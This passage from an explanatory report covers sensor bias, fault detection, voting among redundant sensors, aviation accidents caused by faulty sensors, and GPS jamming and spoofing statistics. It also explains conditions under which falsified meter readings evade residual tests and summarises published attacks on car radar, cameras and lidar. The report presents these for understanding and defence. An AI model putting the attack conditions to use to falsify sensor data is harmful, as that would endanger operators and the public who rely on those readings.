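to a real change in temperature, whatever actually happened. An operator who sees only the two estimates could easily mistake this assumption for a measurement.

Chughtai develops filters that estimate biases in this way and tests them on both lasting and brief biases. Some of the filters also handle outliers, which need different treatment because a filter should ignore a single wild reading but can keep using a biased sensor after subtracting the bias.

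Automatic correction is risky when the cause of a shift is unclear. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes factories that estimate the shift from the cumulative sum and adjust the machine by that amount. In the example above, the estimate is 5.2, somewhat below the true shift of about 6.5, because it includes six readings from before the change. Adjusting by 5.2 is reasonable if the process has shifted, but if the sensor has shifted instead, the adjustment moves a process that was running correctly off target by 5.2.

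### Physical models and learned detectors

Engineers can train a fault detector on records from healthy and faulty machines, so that it learns the patterns that go with each fault. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares learned detectors with detectors that use physical models. A physical model requires accurate equations, which engineers may not have for a complicated machine, and any disturbance that the equations leave out appears in the residual. Learned detectors work without equations, but they depend on training examples, and no set of examples contains every fault.

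Their own method combines a physical model, which predicts how the machine should behave, with neural networks that estimate the faults in its sensors and in its *actuators*, the parts that move or push something. The researchers train the networks in advance, but the last layer of each keeps adjusting while the machine runs, so that it can respond to faults that were not in the training data. They prove that the errors of the estimates stay within a bound, but not that the estimates become correct. Their example is controlling a spacecraft's orientation, where the physics is unusually well understood, so a factory or a hospital might benefit less from the physical model.

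They also prove when faults can be told apart. Each fault changes the measurements in a particular pattern. A detector can isolate a fault if no combination of the other faults produces the same pattern. Otherwise, no detector of this type can, however well trained. A designer can check this condition before building anything and add a sensor where two faults would look the same.

A learned detector also treats a bias as normal if the sensor already had it when engineers recorded the "healthy" data. Retraining on recent data causes the same problem with drift, since each new version learns the latest error as normal. A physical model can expose biased readings because they may violate a law such as the conservation of energy. It therefore makes sense to use physical equations wherever they are reliable and to use the learned part only for what they can't predict.

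### Falsifications that leave no residual

In many systems, software estimates several unknown quantities from a larger number of measurements. The measurements satisfy

$$z = Hx + e ,$$

where $x$ lists the unknown quantities, $z$ the readings and $e$ the noise. The matrix $H$ describes how the readings depend on the unknowns. The software chooses the estimate $\hat{x}$ that makes the residual $z - H\hat{x}$ as small as possible, in the sense of least squares.

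Suppose a pipe splits into two branches, with a meter on each branch and one on the main pipe. The true flows in the branches are 30 and 20 litres a minute, and the main pipe carries 50. There are two unknowns and three readings:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

If the first meter reads 36 instead of 30, the readings no longer add up. The best fit is 34 and 18, and the residuals are 2, 2 and −2. With noise of 1 litre a minute, their squares sum to 12, above the threshold of 6.63 for one independent check (three readings minus two unknowns). The test detects the fault but can't locate it, because the residuals would be the same if the second meter read 6 too high or the main meter read 6 too low.

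Now suppose the first meter and the main meter both read 6 too high, giving 36, 20 and 56. These readings add up, so the software estimates flows of 36 and 20, and every residual is zero.

This works for any system of this form. Let someone add a falsification $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any list of errors in the unknowns. The readings become

$$z + Hc = H(x + c) + e ,$$

which is exactly what honest meters would read if the true state were $x + c$. The least-squares estimate therefore shifts from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

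$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} .$$

The residual is the same as before, so no test based on it can detect the change, whatever its threshold. Liu, Ning and Reiter published this result in 2009 for software that estimates the state of electric power grids. An attacker needs to know $H$ and control every meter whose entry in $Hc$ is not zero, so hacking a single sensor is not enough.

The same algebra applies to errors that no attacker caused. The simplest case is the thermometers in the first section, which all shared a bias of 3 degrees. There is one unknown, $H$ is a column of ones, and the shared bias is $H$ times 3.

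### Protected meters, separate physics and test signals

Protecting some of the meters limits what an attacker can choose for $c$. If nobody can alter the two branch meters, both entries of $c$ must be zero, and no hidden falsification is possible. Protecting only the main meter is not enough, because an attacker can raise one branch by 6 and lower the other by 6. In general, the protected meters must determine every unknown on their own, so there must be at least as many of them as unknowns, which is often still far fewer than the total number of meters. A protected meter can still read wrong because of an internal fault.

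A second model, based on different physics, makes a falsified reading harder to hide because the reading must agree with both models. If the first branch fills a tank and its flow reading is 6 litres a minute too high, after an hour the predicted volume will be 360 litres more than the tank contains. To hide this, an attacker would have to falsify the level gauge as well. The gauge helps most if it has its own wiring and a different maker, since otherwise the same intrusion or fault may affect both sensors.

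An operator can also test a flow meter by having the controller open and close a valve by small random amounts while software checks whether the meter's readings follow. If each change alters the flow by a fifth of the noise, it takes about 225 readings to tell a healthy meter from a frozen one with a margin of three standard errors. The same check catches an attacker who replays old recordings, because the recordings don't reflect the current valve changes. Finding a scale error of 10% takes a hundred times as many readings. The check can't detect a constant bias, because a meter that always reads 6 too high still follows every change. An attacker who can see the controller's commands can also fake the response.

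### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Some biases come from a sensor's design, so every unit has them. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two colours differently from oxygen-poor blood. Infobae's *Oxímetro de pulso experimental preciso independientemente del tono de piel, según investigadores* (2026) explains that melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs and scatters the light, so the devices overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin.

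A second oximeter of the same design doesn't help, because it tends to make the same error on the same patient. The readings agree and the residuals are small. A cumulative sum that starts when the nurse attaches the clip doesn't help either, because it has no unbiased reading from this patient for comparison. If a ward monitor raises an alarm below 90%, it won't raise one for a patient whose oxygen saturation is 87% but whose oximeter reads 91%.

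The outside reference for a pulse oximeter is a laboratory test of arterial blood. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. It counted how often the true oxygen saturation was below 88%, which is dangerously low, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92–96%.

| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
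|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan hospital | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

The 17% is a share of the measurements in which the oximeter read 92–96%, so Infobae is wrong to give it as the share of Black patients whose low oxygen the devices may miss. The study also used the race in patients' records, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. But changes in oxygen levels within the ten minutes are unlikely to explain the gap, because there is no obvious reason why levels would fall more often in one group.

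Hospitals had both kinds of measurement for decades. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* cites a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues, who note that the first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago. A doctor who sees one patient's two values differ by a few points can attribute the difference to noise. The bias shows only when someone collects many pairs of values and separates them by group.

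The error also affects rules that use the readings. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during sleep, and doctors judge severity by how often this happens. The usual scoring rules count shallow breathing as an event only if blood oxygen falls by 3 or 4 percentage points or the sleeper briefly wakes. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham. Among breathing events that the researchers identified from airflow, the oxygen-based rule picked up roughly 20% fewer in Black participants than in white ones.

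The undercount suggests that the sensor's error grows as oxygen falls, which would make each fall look smaller than it is. A constant bias would not have this effect, because it cancels out when the rule subtracts one reading from another. Differences in how quickly people's oxygen drops could also contribute. If the rule misses a fifth of the events in a patient who has 17 an hour, it counts 13.6, which changes the classification from moderate to mild apnoea under the usual cut-off of 15.

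### What the US regulator asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale in the United States, recommended in 2013 that makers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports on a study in the medical journal JAMA that searched the summaries of FDA clearances for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A maker may have run the tests without mentioning them in the summary, so the study does not show that 75% of these devices were untested. But a hospital comparing devices can't find the results in those summaries.

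The FDA issued a public warning in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025, its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* proposed stricter testing and a prominent label statement for devices that perform comparably across skin tones. The draft is "not for implementation", and even a final version would be a recommendation. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria without major changes. If their makers submit the data, it generally intends to review the new labels within 30 days.

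Nearly two years later, the draft was still not final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a plan from the agency's device centre, put pulse oximeters on its "Under Construction" list. According to the plan's web page, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, the centre intends to develop the documents on this list as resources permit, and lists separately those it intends to publish within the year. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the centre's announcements, shows no final version between early August and 25 November 2026. The centre aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period. For this draft, the three years end in March 2028.

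Some manufacturers already report testing their oximeters on different skin tones. In April 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of its oximeter standard, ISO (2026). Medtronic (2026), which makes oximeters, links the standard to a growing focus on testing "defined skin tone groups". The company says it tested its own new system on the full range of skin tones, but gives no accuracy figures. Philips (2026) reports that its new sensor had a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 3 that the standard recommends, and that accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between participants with light and dark skin.

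That typical error is a root mean square, like the one in the thermometer formula, so it combines bias and noise and does not show the direction of either. It can also hide a group that does badly. Suppose 85 of 100 participants have a typical error of 1.5 points and the other 15 have one of 6. The figure for all 100 is

$$\sqrt{0.85 \times 1.5^2 + 0.15 \times 6^2} = 2.7 ,$$

and the device meets the recommended 3. Separate figures for each group, such as those from Philips, solve that problem. They would be more useful still if they included the average error with its sign, because two groups can have the same typical error while the oximeter reads high in one and low in the other.

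Researchers at Tufts University have built a prototype oximeter that measures skin tone first and then adjusts its light and calculations. Infobae reports that its accuracy is within 1.4–2.9% of standard oximeters. If the comparison was with standard oximeters, the result is weak evidence that the prototype has removed their bias, because a device that copied their error would agree with them even more closely.

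### Calibrating against an outside reference

A bias that every unit shares can be found only by comparing the design with something that does not share it, such as the arterial blood test. The number of comparisons depends on the noise. If paired measurements typically differ by 2 points at random, the average of $n$ pairs has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$. Finding a bias of 1 point with a margin of three standard errors takes

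$$n = \left(\frac{3 \times 2}{1}\right)^2 = 36$$

pairs, in each group that might have its own bias. With 15 people in a group, a bias of 1 point is less than two standard errors and could pass for chance. The pairs should come from different people, because repeated measurements of one person repeat that person's error.

Checks of a sensor against known values should cover the whole range in which it works. A thermometer that reads 5 degrees Celsius too high in boiling water could have a constant bias of 5 degrees or a scale error of 5%. If it also reads 2 degrees in melting ice, it has both kinds of error, adding 2 degrees and exaggerating the temperature by 3%. The corrected temperature is then $(\text{reading} - 2)/1.03$, so a reading of 22.6 means 20 degrees. Checking only in boiling water and subtracting 5 would have given 17.6.

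A calibration is valid only for a limited time because sensors drift. If a sensor drifts by up to 0.1 degrees a month and the system can tolerate an error of 0.5 degrees, it needs recalibrating at least every five months. It is worth keeping a reading from the reference before each adjustment, since a series of these shows how fast the sensor actually drifts.

The reference can also be wrong. Checking the thermometers from the first section at their factory would reveal no error, but a bucket of melting ice would show that they all read 3 degrees too high.

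## Decide which sensors to believe

An aircraft or a car can't stop to test its sensors when they disagree, the way you could test thermometers in melting ice. Its software has to choose a value within a fraction of a second and act on it. It can use one of several simple rules, but each works only if not too many sensors are wrong at once.

### One distance, four rules

Suppose a car is following another car by 50 metres. Three sensors measure the gap, and a working sensor is never more than 2 metres off. Sensor A reads 49, sensor B reads 51, and sensor C, which is faulty, reads 58.

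If the car had only B and C, it could detect that at least one is faulty, because two healthy sensors differ by at most 4 metres and these differ by 7. It couldn't determine which one, because B reading too low would produce the same difference as C reading too high. The average of the two is 54.5 metres, which is 4.5 metres off.

With all three sensors, the car can take the middle reading, 51. If at most one sensor is faulty, the middle reading either comes from a healthy sensor or lies between the readings of two healthy ones. The result would be the same whether C read 58 or 5,800.

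Marzullo's algorithm turns each reading into an interval, here the reading plus or minus 2 metres, which gives 47–51, 49–53 and 56–60. If at most $f$ of $n$ sensors are faulty, at least $n-f$ of the intervals contain the true value, so the software looks for places where at least that many overlap. Here $n=3$ and $f=1$, so it looks for places where two intervals overlap, and finds 49–51. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011), a paper on communication networks for disaster relief, defines the result as the smallest interval that contains all such overlaps. The algorithm takes little computation because the software mainly has to sort the intervals, as *Time/Computationally Optimal Network Architecture* (2013) notes.

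An interval also shows how uncertain the answer is. If C reads 54, its interval overlaps B's between 52 and 53, and the result widens to 49–53. However, a small change in a faulty sensor can make the result jump. With C at 55, its interval still touches B's and the answer is 49–53. At 55.1, they no longer touch and the answer shrinks to 49–51, so a 10-centimetre change in C moves the upper end by 2 metres. A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids this by running from the $(f+1)$th largest lower end to the $(f+1)$th smallest upper end. It gives 49–53 in both cases, but its result is sometimes wider than necessary.

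The fourth rule weights each sensor by its recent reliability. The weight is usually one divided by the square of the sensor's typical error. If A and B have lately been off by about 1 metre and C by 4, their weights are 1, 1 and 1/16, and the weighted average is 50.2. This helps only if C has been unreliable for a while. If it failed a moment ago, all three weights are still equal and the result is the plain average, 52.7. If the software measures reliability by how little a sensor's readings scatter, it will give a frozen sensor the highest weight, because its readings don't change at all.

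| Rule | Only C is wrong (49, 51, 58) | A and C are wrong alike (58, 51, 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 52.7 | 55.7 |
| Middle reading | 51 | 58 |
| Overlap of intervals | 49–51 | 56–60 |
| Weighted, with C known to be unreliable | 50.2 | 54.6 |

When one sensor is wrong, all four rules get close to 50 metres or at least limit the error. When two are wrong in the same way, the middle reading and the overlap are less accurate than the plain average.

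Software can also set a suspect sensor's weight to zero. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (Chidambaram, Hylbert and Silva, 2025) simulates a satellite that works out which way it is pointing from a gyroscope, a magnetometer and a star tracker. The software applies a residual test to each sensor and excludes any that fail. In one run it ignored a 0.3-second spike and kept an accurate estimate. It also kept using a gyroscope with a constant bias. One common type of Kalman filter corrected the bias, but a simpler type did not.

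The test has a confidence level of 95%, so a healthy sensor fails it about once in 20 readings. That does little harm if the software ignores the sensor for only one reading. Excluding a sensor for the rest of a journey is riskier, because the excluded sensor may be the one that works.

### How many sensors and computers are enough

A system that votes among redundant sensors needs $2f+1$ of them to tolerate $f$ bad readings, so three for one fault and five for two. With only $2f$, the $f$ bad sensors could all read 58 while the $f$ good ones read 50, and no rule could tell from the readings alone which group is right. One more good sensor gives the correct reading a majority.

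*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) sets the same condition, $N - 2q \ge 1$, for a car with $N$ sensors, of which an attacker controls $q$. Every group of $N-q$ sensors then includes at least one unattacked sensor. If all the sensors in such a group agree, they agree with an unattacked one, so they can't be far wrong. In the example, the software would compare every pair. A and B differ by 2 metres, B and C by 7, and A and C by 9, so it would average A and B and get exactly 50.

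Interval methods benefit from having more sensors than this minimum. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors, with one to seven of them faulty. Marzullo's algorithm and a related one by Brooks and Iyengar did well while at most a third of the sensors (three) were faulty, although six healthy sensors could outvote four faulty ones. This is because a faulty sensor can make the answer vague. If each sensor reports its own uncertainty, C might report only that the gap is between 0 and 100 metres. Two intervals then overlap everywhere from 47 to 53, a range wider than either healthy interval. With a fourth sensor that reads 50, the software can require three overlapping intervals, which narrows the answer to 48–52.

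All this assumes a single voter that receives every reading and works correctly. Some aircraft and spacecraft have several computers so that no single failure disables the system. These computers have to agree on the readings before they vote, but a faulty computer can send conflicting values to the others.

Suppose computer 1 reads a sensor and passes the value to computers 2 and 3, which then tell each other what they received. Computer 2 received 50 from computer 1, but computer 3 reports having received 58. There are two possible explanations:

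- Computer 3 is faulty and has misreported the value. Computer 2 should then use 50, which a healthy computer sent it.
- Computer 1 is faulty and sent two different values. Computers 2 and 3 should then both use the same value, whichever it is.

Computer 2 receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to use 50 in both. By the same reasoning, computer 3 has to use 58. If computer 1 is faulty, computers 2 and 3 are healthy but act on different distances.

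A fourth computer solves this. Computers 2, 3 and 4 each receive a value from computer 1, exchange what they received and take the majority. If computer 1 is faulty and sends 50, 58 and 50, all three hold the same list and choose 50. If computer 3 is faulty instead, computers 2 and 4 each hold two 50s and one false value, so they also choose 50. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that tolerating $f$ faulty computers in this way requires at least $3f+1$ computers in total.

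Digital signatures lower this number because no computer can then alter another's message undetected. If computer 1 signed two conflicting values, computers 2 and 3 would see both, conclude that computer 1 is faulty, and switch to the same agreed default. Three computers are then enough to tolerate one fault. Signatures don't lower the number of sensors needed, because a healthy computer will still sign a wrong reading.

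Estimates can also agree without being accurate. In the 2022 simulation, two computers each combined the ten sensors, and the setting that brought their estimates closest together also made them least accurate.

### When sensors measure different things

When sensors measure different parts of a state that changes over time, what they measure matters as well as how many there are. Suppose a train's state consists of its position and speed. A position sensor is enough to find both, because speed can be calculated from successive positions, but a speedometer can be used to find the position only if the starting point is known. Engineers call a state *observable* if the available readings, collected over time, determine it.

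Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi worked out how many corrupted sensors such a system can tolerate, and Shoukry and Tabuada named the condition *2s-sparse observability*. According to *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018), software can recover the state despite $s$ attacked sensors if and only if the state would still be observable after removing any $2s$ sensors.

A train with three position sensors and two speedometers passes this test for $s=1$, because removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor. A train with two position sensors and three speedometers also has five sensors, but it fails. If one position sensor puts the train at kilometre 10 and the other puts it at kilometre 15, the speedometers can't show which one is right, because three readings of 80 km/h are consistent with both positions.

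The state must be recoverable after removing any $2s$ sensors, even though the attacker controls only $s$. If removing $2s$ sensors leaves the state ambiguous, two different journeys produce the same readings on all the remaining sensors. The attacker can then make half of the $2s$ sensors match the false journey while the other half match the true one, and the software cannot tell which half has been corrupted. If every sensor could determine the whole state on its own, the condition would simply require at least $2s+1$ sensors.

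Checking the condition is easy for a train but hard for a large system. To confirm that a plant with 100 sensors can withstand attacks on five of them, an engineer would have to consider all of the roughly 17 trillion ways to remove ten. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* proves that finding the smallest set of sensors whose removal would be damaging is NP-hard, meaning that in the worst cases, the computation required by every known method grows explosively with the size of the system.

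### When the majority shares a fault

All these numbers treat $f$ or $s$ as known. A designer usually gets it from failure rates, assuming that sensors fail independently. Earlier, three sensors that each fail with a probability of one in a thousand per hour had a chance of about three in a million that two would fail in the same hour. Now suppose that one failure in twenty has a cause that hits all the sensors, such as ice or a design flaw. The chance of a shared failure is then

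$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{1000} = 50 \text{ in a million} ,$$

about seventeen times the independent risk. Going from three sensors to five lowers the independent risk to about one in a hundred million, but leaves the 50 in a million unchanged. Two accidents with Airbus aircraft show how this happens.

Both involve the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If it gets too large, the wings stall, meaning they no longer provide enough lift. The aircraft measures this angle with three sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow. In normal operation, the aircraft's software uses their readings to stop pilots from stalling the aircraft.

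### Perpignan, 2008

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people on board. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French accident investigators, the flight was meant to check the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner at the end of a lease.

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the vanes are heated but the insides of the sensor bodies are not. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at about 32,000 feet. They stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to Albright's case study, which reproduces much of BEA's final report. Both angles were normal for cruising flight and close to each other, so the monitoring system gave no warning.

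Near the end of the flight, the crew tested the stall protection. The captain slowed the aircraft and pulled its nose up, expecting the protection to activate. It never did, because two sensors agreed on an angle of about 4 degrees and the software disregarded the third, which was working. The working sensor did trigger the stall warning when the speed had fallen to 99 knots, 62 seconds before the recordings ended.

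Another part of the aircraft had detected the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results disagreed, so the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. Comparing estimates based on different physical quantities had revealed a fault that comparing identical sensors missed.

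Other factors besides the frozen sensors contributed to the crash. The crew had no training for such test flights and began the test at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual required at least 10,000. After the stall warning, the captain couldn't get the nose down because the horizontal stabiliser at the tail was still fully nose-up and the engines were at full thrust.

### Bilbao, 2014

On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. The German accident investigator BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) describes how two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors stuck within about ten minutes, at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The angle at which stall protection acts falls as the aircraft gets faster, and during the climb it dropped below the frozen value. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the software pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't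 happening.

The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, although the co-pilot was pulling back on his stick. The commander took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

BFU also describes the voting rule, in which the computers average the three angles and reject a sensor that is too far from the average. Suppose the two frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the working one reads 1.5. The average is 3.5, so the working sensor is 2 degrees away and each frozen one is 1 degree away. When two sensors are stuck at the same value, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are, so the computers reject it first.

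But this vote did not cause the dive. The computers rejected sensor 3 about a minute after the nose went down. Until then they had used it only as a check, because under the rule they take the angle from sensors 1 and 2 as long as both pass.

The rejection made the fault harder to find. The aircraft's fault message named sensor 3, and technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the unit that processes its signal. The crew did so, but nothing changed, so they switched it back on. The technicians then looked at the angles the aircraft had transmitted and wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off unit 2. That put the flight controls into a simpler mode without this protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. It landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

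A month later Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened, and warned that even pulling the stick all the way back might not stop the nose from dropping. EASA's *Angle of Attack Sensors* (2015), a directive from the European aviation regulator, then dealt with replacing the sensors. BFU had examined the three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain why they stuck.

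Voting can't help when every sensor fails. EASA (2012) describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during a climb. The regulator suspected the conical plates fitted with the sensors, which would give all the blockages a single cause. More sensors with the same plates would probably have added wrong readings to the vote. A check for frozen readings would not depend on a majority of sensors being right. On the A321, such a check would have had almost seven minutes to detect the fault, from when the second sensor stuck until the dive began.

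### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Software can also fail because it never compares its sensors' readings. On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam, and nine people died. The plane had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reports that the left one read −8 feet during the approach, while the right one was correct.

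The automatic throttle used the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left system had detected its own error. It didn't, so the throttle cut the engines to minimum thrust, which it normally does just before touchdown, below 27 feet. Meanwhile the autopilot, which was using a different height from the right altimeter, kept raising the nose to hold the slowing aircraft on its path.

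The stall warning came at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the automatic throttle pulled the levers back. Nine seconds after the warning began, someone pushed them fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover. The Board also faults the crew for not monitoring the speed and for carrying out the recovery incorrectly.

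Boeing told the Board that if one system fails in flight, the other takes over as its backup, but this happens only when the system recognises the failure. If a wrong reading passes as valid, the backup goes unused. The 737 MAX later had a similar weakness when its software acted on one faulty sensor.

Comparing the two altimeters would have revealed the fault, though not which one was wrong. That would probably have been enough, because the software could have disconnected the automatic throttle and alerted the pilots without knowing the true height. It could also have identified the faulty altimeter from its reading, since an aircraft in flight can't be 8 feet below the ground. Two sensors can be enough when there is a safe way to continue without either, as there was here with three pilots in the cockpit.

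### Cameras, radar and lidar

Many self-driving cars combine cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses, to avoid shared faults. Low sun can blind a camera but has no effect on radar, and radar works in fog that scatters laser light. Natural conditions should therefore cause shared faults less often than they would with three identical sensors, though heavy rain can impair a camera and a lidar at once.

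The protection against an attacker depends on how the car combines the sensors. Suppose each of $n$ sensors can detect an obstacle alone, and the car brakes when at least $k$ of them do. An attacker then has to deceive $k$ sensors to create a phantom obstacle and $n-k+1$ to hide a real one. These two numbers add to $n+1$, so changing $k$ to make one attack harder makes the other easier.

| The car brakes when | Sensors to deceive to create a phantom | Sensors to deceive to hide an obstacle |
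|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects something | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three do | 2 | 2 |
| All three do | 3 | 1 |

Researchers have deceived single sensors on production cars. In 2016 Yan, Xu and Liu jammed the radar of a stationary Tesla Model S, and the object in front of it disappeared from the car's display. In 2020 Nassi and colleagues projected the image of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a moving Tesla Model X, and the car slowed down. The car also had radar, which gets no echo from a projection, so it seems to have acted on the camera alone. Braking on one sensor's detection is reasonable, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than hitting someone, but it means that the radar gave no protection against projected images.

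Researchers have now tested attacks on lidar with moving vehicles as well as in the laboratory. In 2025 Sato and colleagues reported an attack that tracked an approaching vehicle and aimed laser pulses at its lidar. When the vehicle was travelling at 60 km/h, the attack removed real objects from the lidar's data in at least 96% of attempts. They used test vehicles and attacked only the lidar, so the result doesn't show that a production car with a working camera and radar would have hit anything.

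A single object can deceive several sensors at once. In 2021 Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shape made both camera and lidar software miss them. The same shape could affect both because the two sensors observe the same surface. They tested 3D-printed versions with real cameras and lidars but ran the driving tests in a simulator, where a self-driving system hit the object every time. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues described objects that also deceived radar, and tested them on a research vehicle.

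Deceiving one sensor may even be enough. Many systems now feed camera and lidar data into a single neural network, and Cheng and colleagues tested several of these in 2024, mostly on recorded driving data. An image patch that affected only the camera cut a standard measure of detection quality by more than half, although the lidar data were intact. Such a network learns from examples how much to rely on each sensor, rather than taking a vote. If the camera was nearly always right in training, the network may rely on the camera even when it is wrong.

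The claim that different sensor types protect each other is therefore well founded for most natural faults. It also holds against an attacker who can reach only one sensor, provided that the car compares the sensors and its rule for comparing them suits the kind of attack. The protection is weak against someone who can put an object on the road, because the same object can mislead several sensors at once. None of these experiments deceived several sensors of a moving production car at once, so they don't show how such a car would respond.

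Different sensor types also measure different things. Radar and lidar can both detect a car ahead, but only the camera can detect whether a traffic light is red. A car with all three types therefore has only one that can read the light, just as the train with five sensors had only two for its position. A stored map can confirm where the permanent stop signs are, but not a temporary one at roadworks.

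## Satellite navigation under jamming and spoofing

A second GPS receiver protects a ship or aircraft if the first one breaks, but not against jamming or spoofing, because both receivers pick up the same signals. In *jamming*, attackers drown out the satellites' signals, so receivers lose their position. In *spoofing*, attackers replace the signals with false ones that receivers accept. Both now affect thousands of aircraft and ships, making satellite navigation the largest current case of deliberately falsified sensor data.

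### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light, $c$, to get the distance. But its own clock is cheap, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. It therefore treats the clock error $b$ as a fourth unknown, alongside the three coordinates of its position $x$. For a satellite at $s_i$, the measured distance is

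$$\rho_i = |x - s_i| + c\,b + e_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is noise. Four satellites give four equations, enough to find both position and time.

Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer, so its signal can arrive equally strong with only a millionth of the power. Receivers can tolerate interference much stronger than the satellite signal, but a small transmitter can still overwhelm them over a wide area. The specifications for civilian signals are public so that anyone can build a receiver, but forgers can also use them to learn what to imitate.

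### Counting the flights affected

The most consistent figures come from aircraft data. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airline trade association IATA, reports that GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The 2025 figure is 57.1 and may rise as late data arrive. Some of these losses may be equipment faults, since a signal loss alone doesn't show its cause. The count also misses spoofing that never interrupts the signal, which IATA is still developing a way to measure.

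Crews report far fewer events than the recorded data show. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counts 36,253 reports from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. The recorded rate was at least fifty times as high, though the two collections may not cover the same flights. About 10,500 of the reports, or 500 a month, concerned spoofing, whereas EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites a workgroup's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. Reports may become even less complete because EASA now says airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, though it still wants them to report every case of spoofing.

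News outlets differ on what two widely reported figures from IATA's safety report for 2025 measure. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) says jamming has increased by 67% since 2023 and spoofing by 193%, while the Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes the 67% as a rise in incidents and the 193% as an overall rise. The recorded loss rate grew by 43% over the same period, so the larger figures probably come from a different count.

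EASA also publishes a list of affected regions. Aircraft broadcast their position with a quality code from 0 to 11, and EASA calculates the daily share of aircraft in each region whose code fell from good to poor during the flight. The list for the week to 25 November 2026 has 43 regions, with Ankara first and others as far apart as Yangon, Warsaw and Addis Ababa. EASA looks for spoofing by checking whether an aircraft seems to have moved impossibly fast, so this check misses false positions that move at a believable speed.

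Daily averages can hide short events. On 9 November 2026, aircraft over the southern North Sea lost GPS for 19 minutes. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* counts about 80 affected aircraft from tracking data. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) cites a count of about 50 from another tracker. Only seven flights, all bound for Amsterdam, reported problems to Dutch air traffic control. Belgium's air navigation service received no reports, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft*.

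GPSJAM, a public map of interference, stayed green that day. The map turns an area red when more than 10% of its aircraft had trouble, according to a caption in Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026). A 19-minute event lasts little more than 1% of a day, so it can stay below that threshold even if it affects every aircraft in the area at the time.

The trend also varies by country. Latvia recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). From January to October 2026 it recorded 848, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The drop could mean less jamming, fewer reports of it, or both.

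### Counting the ships

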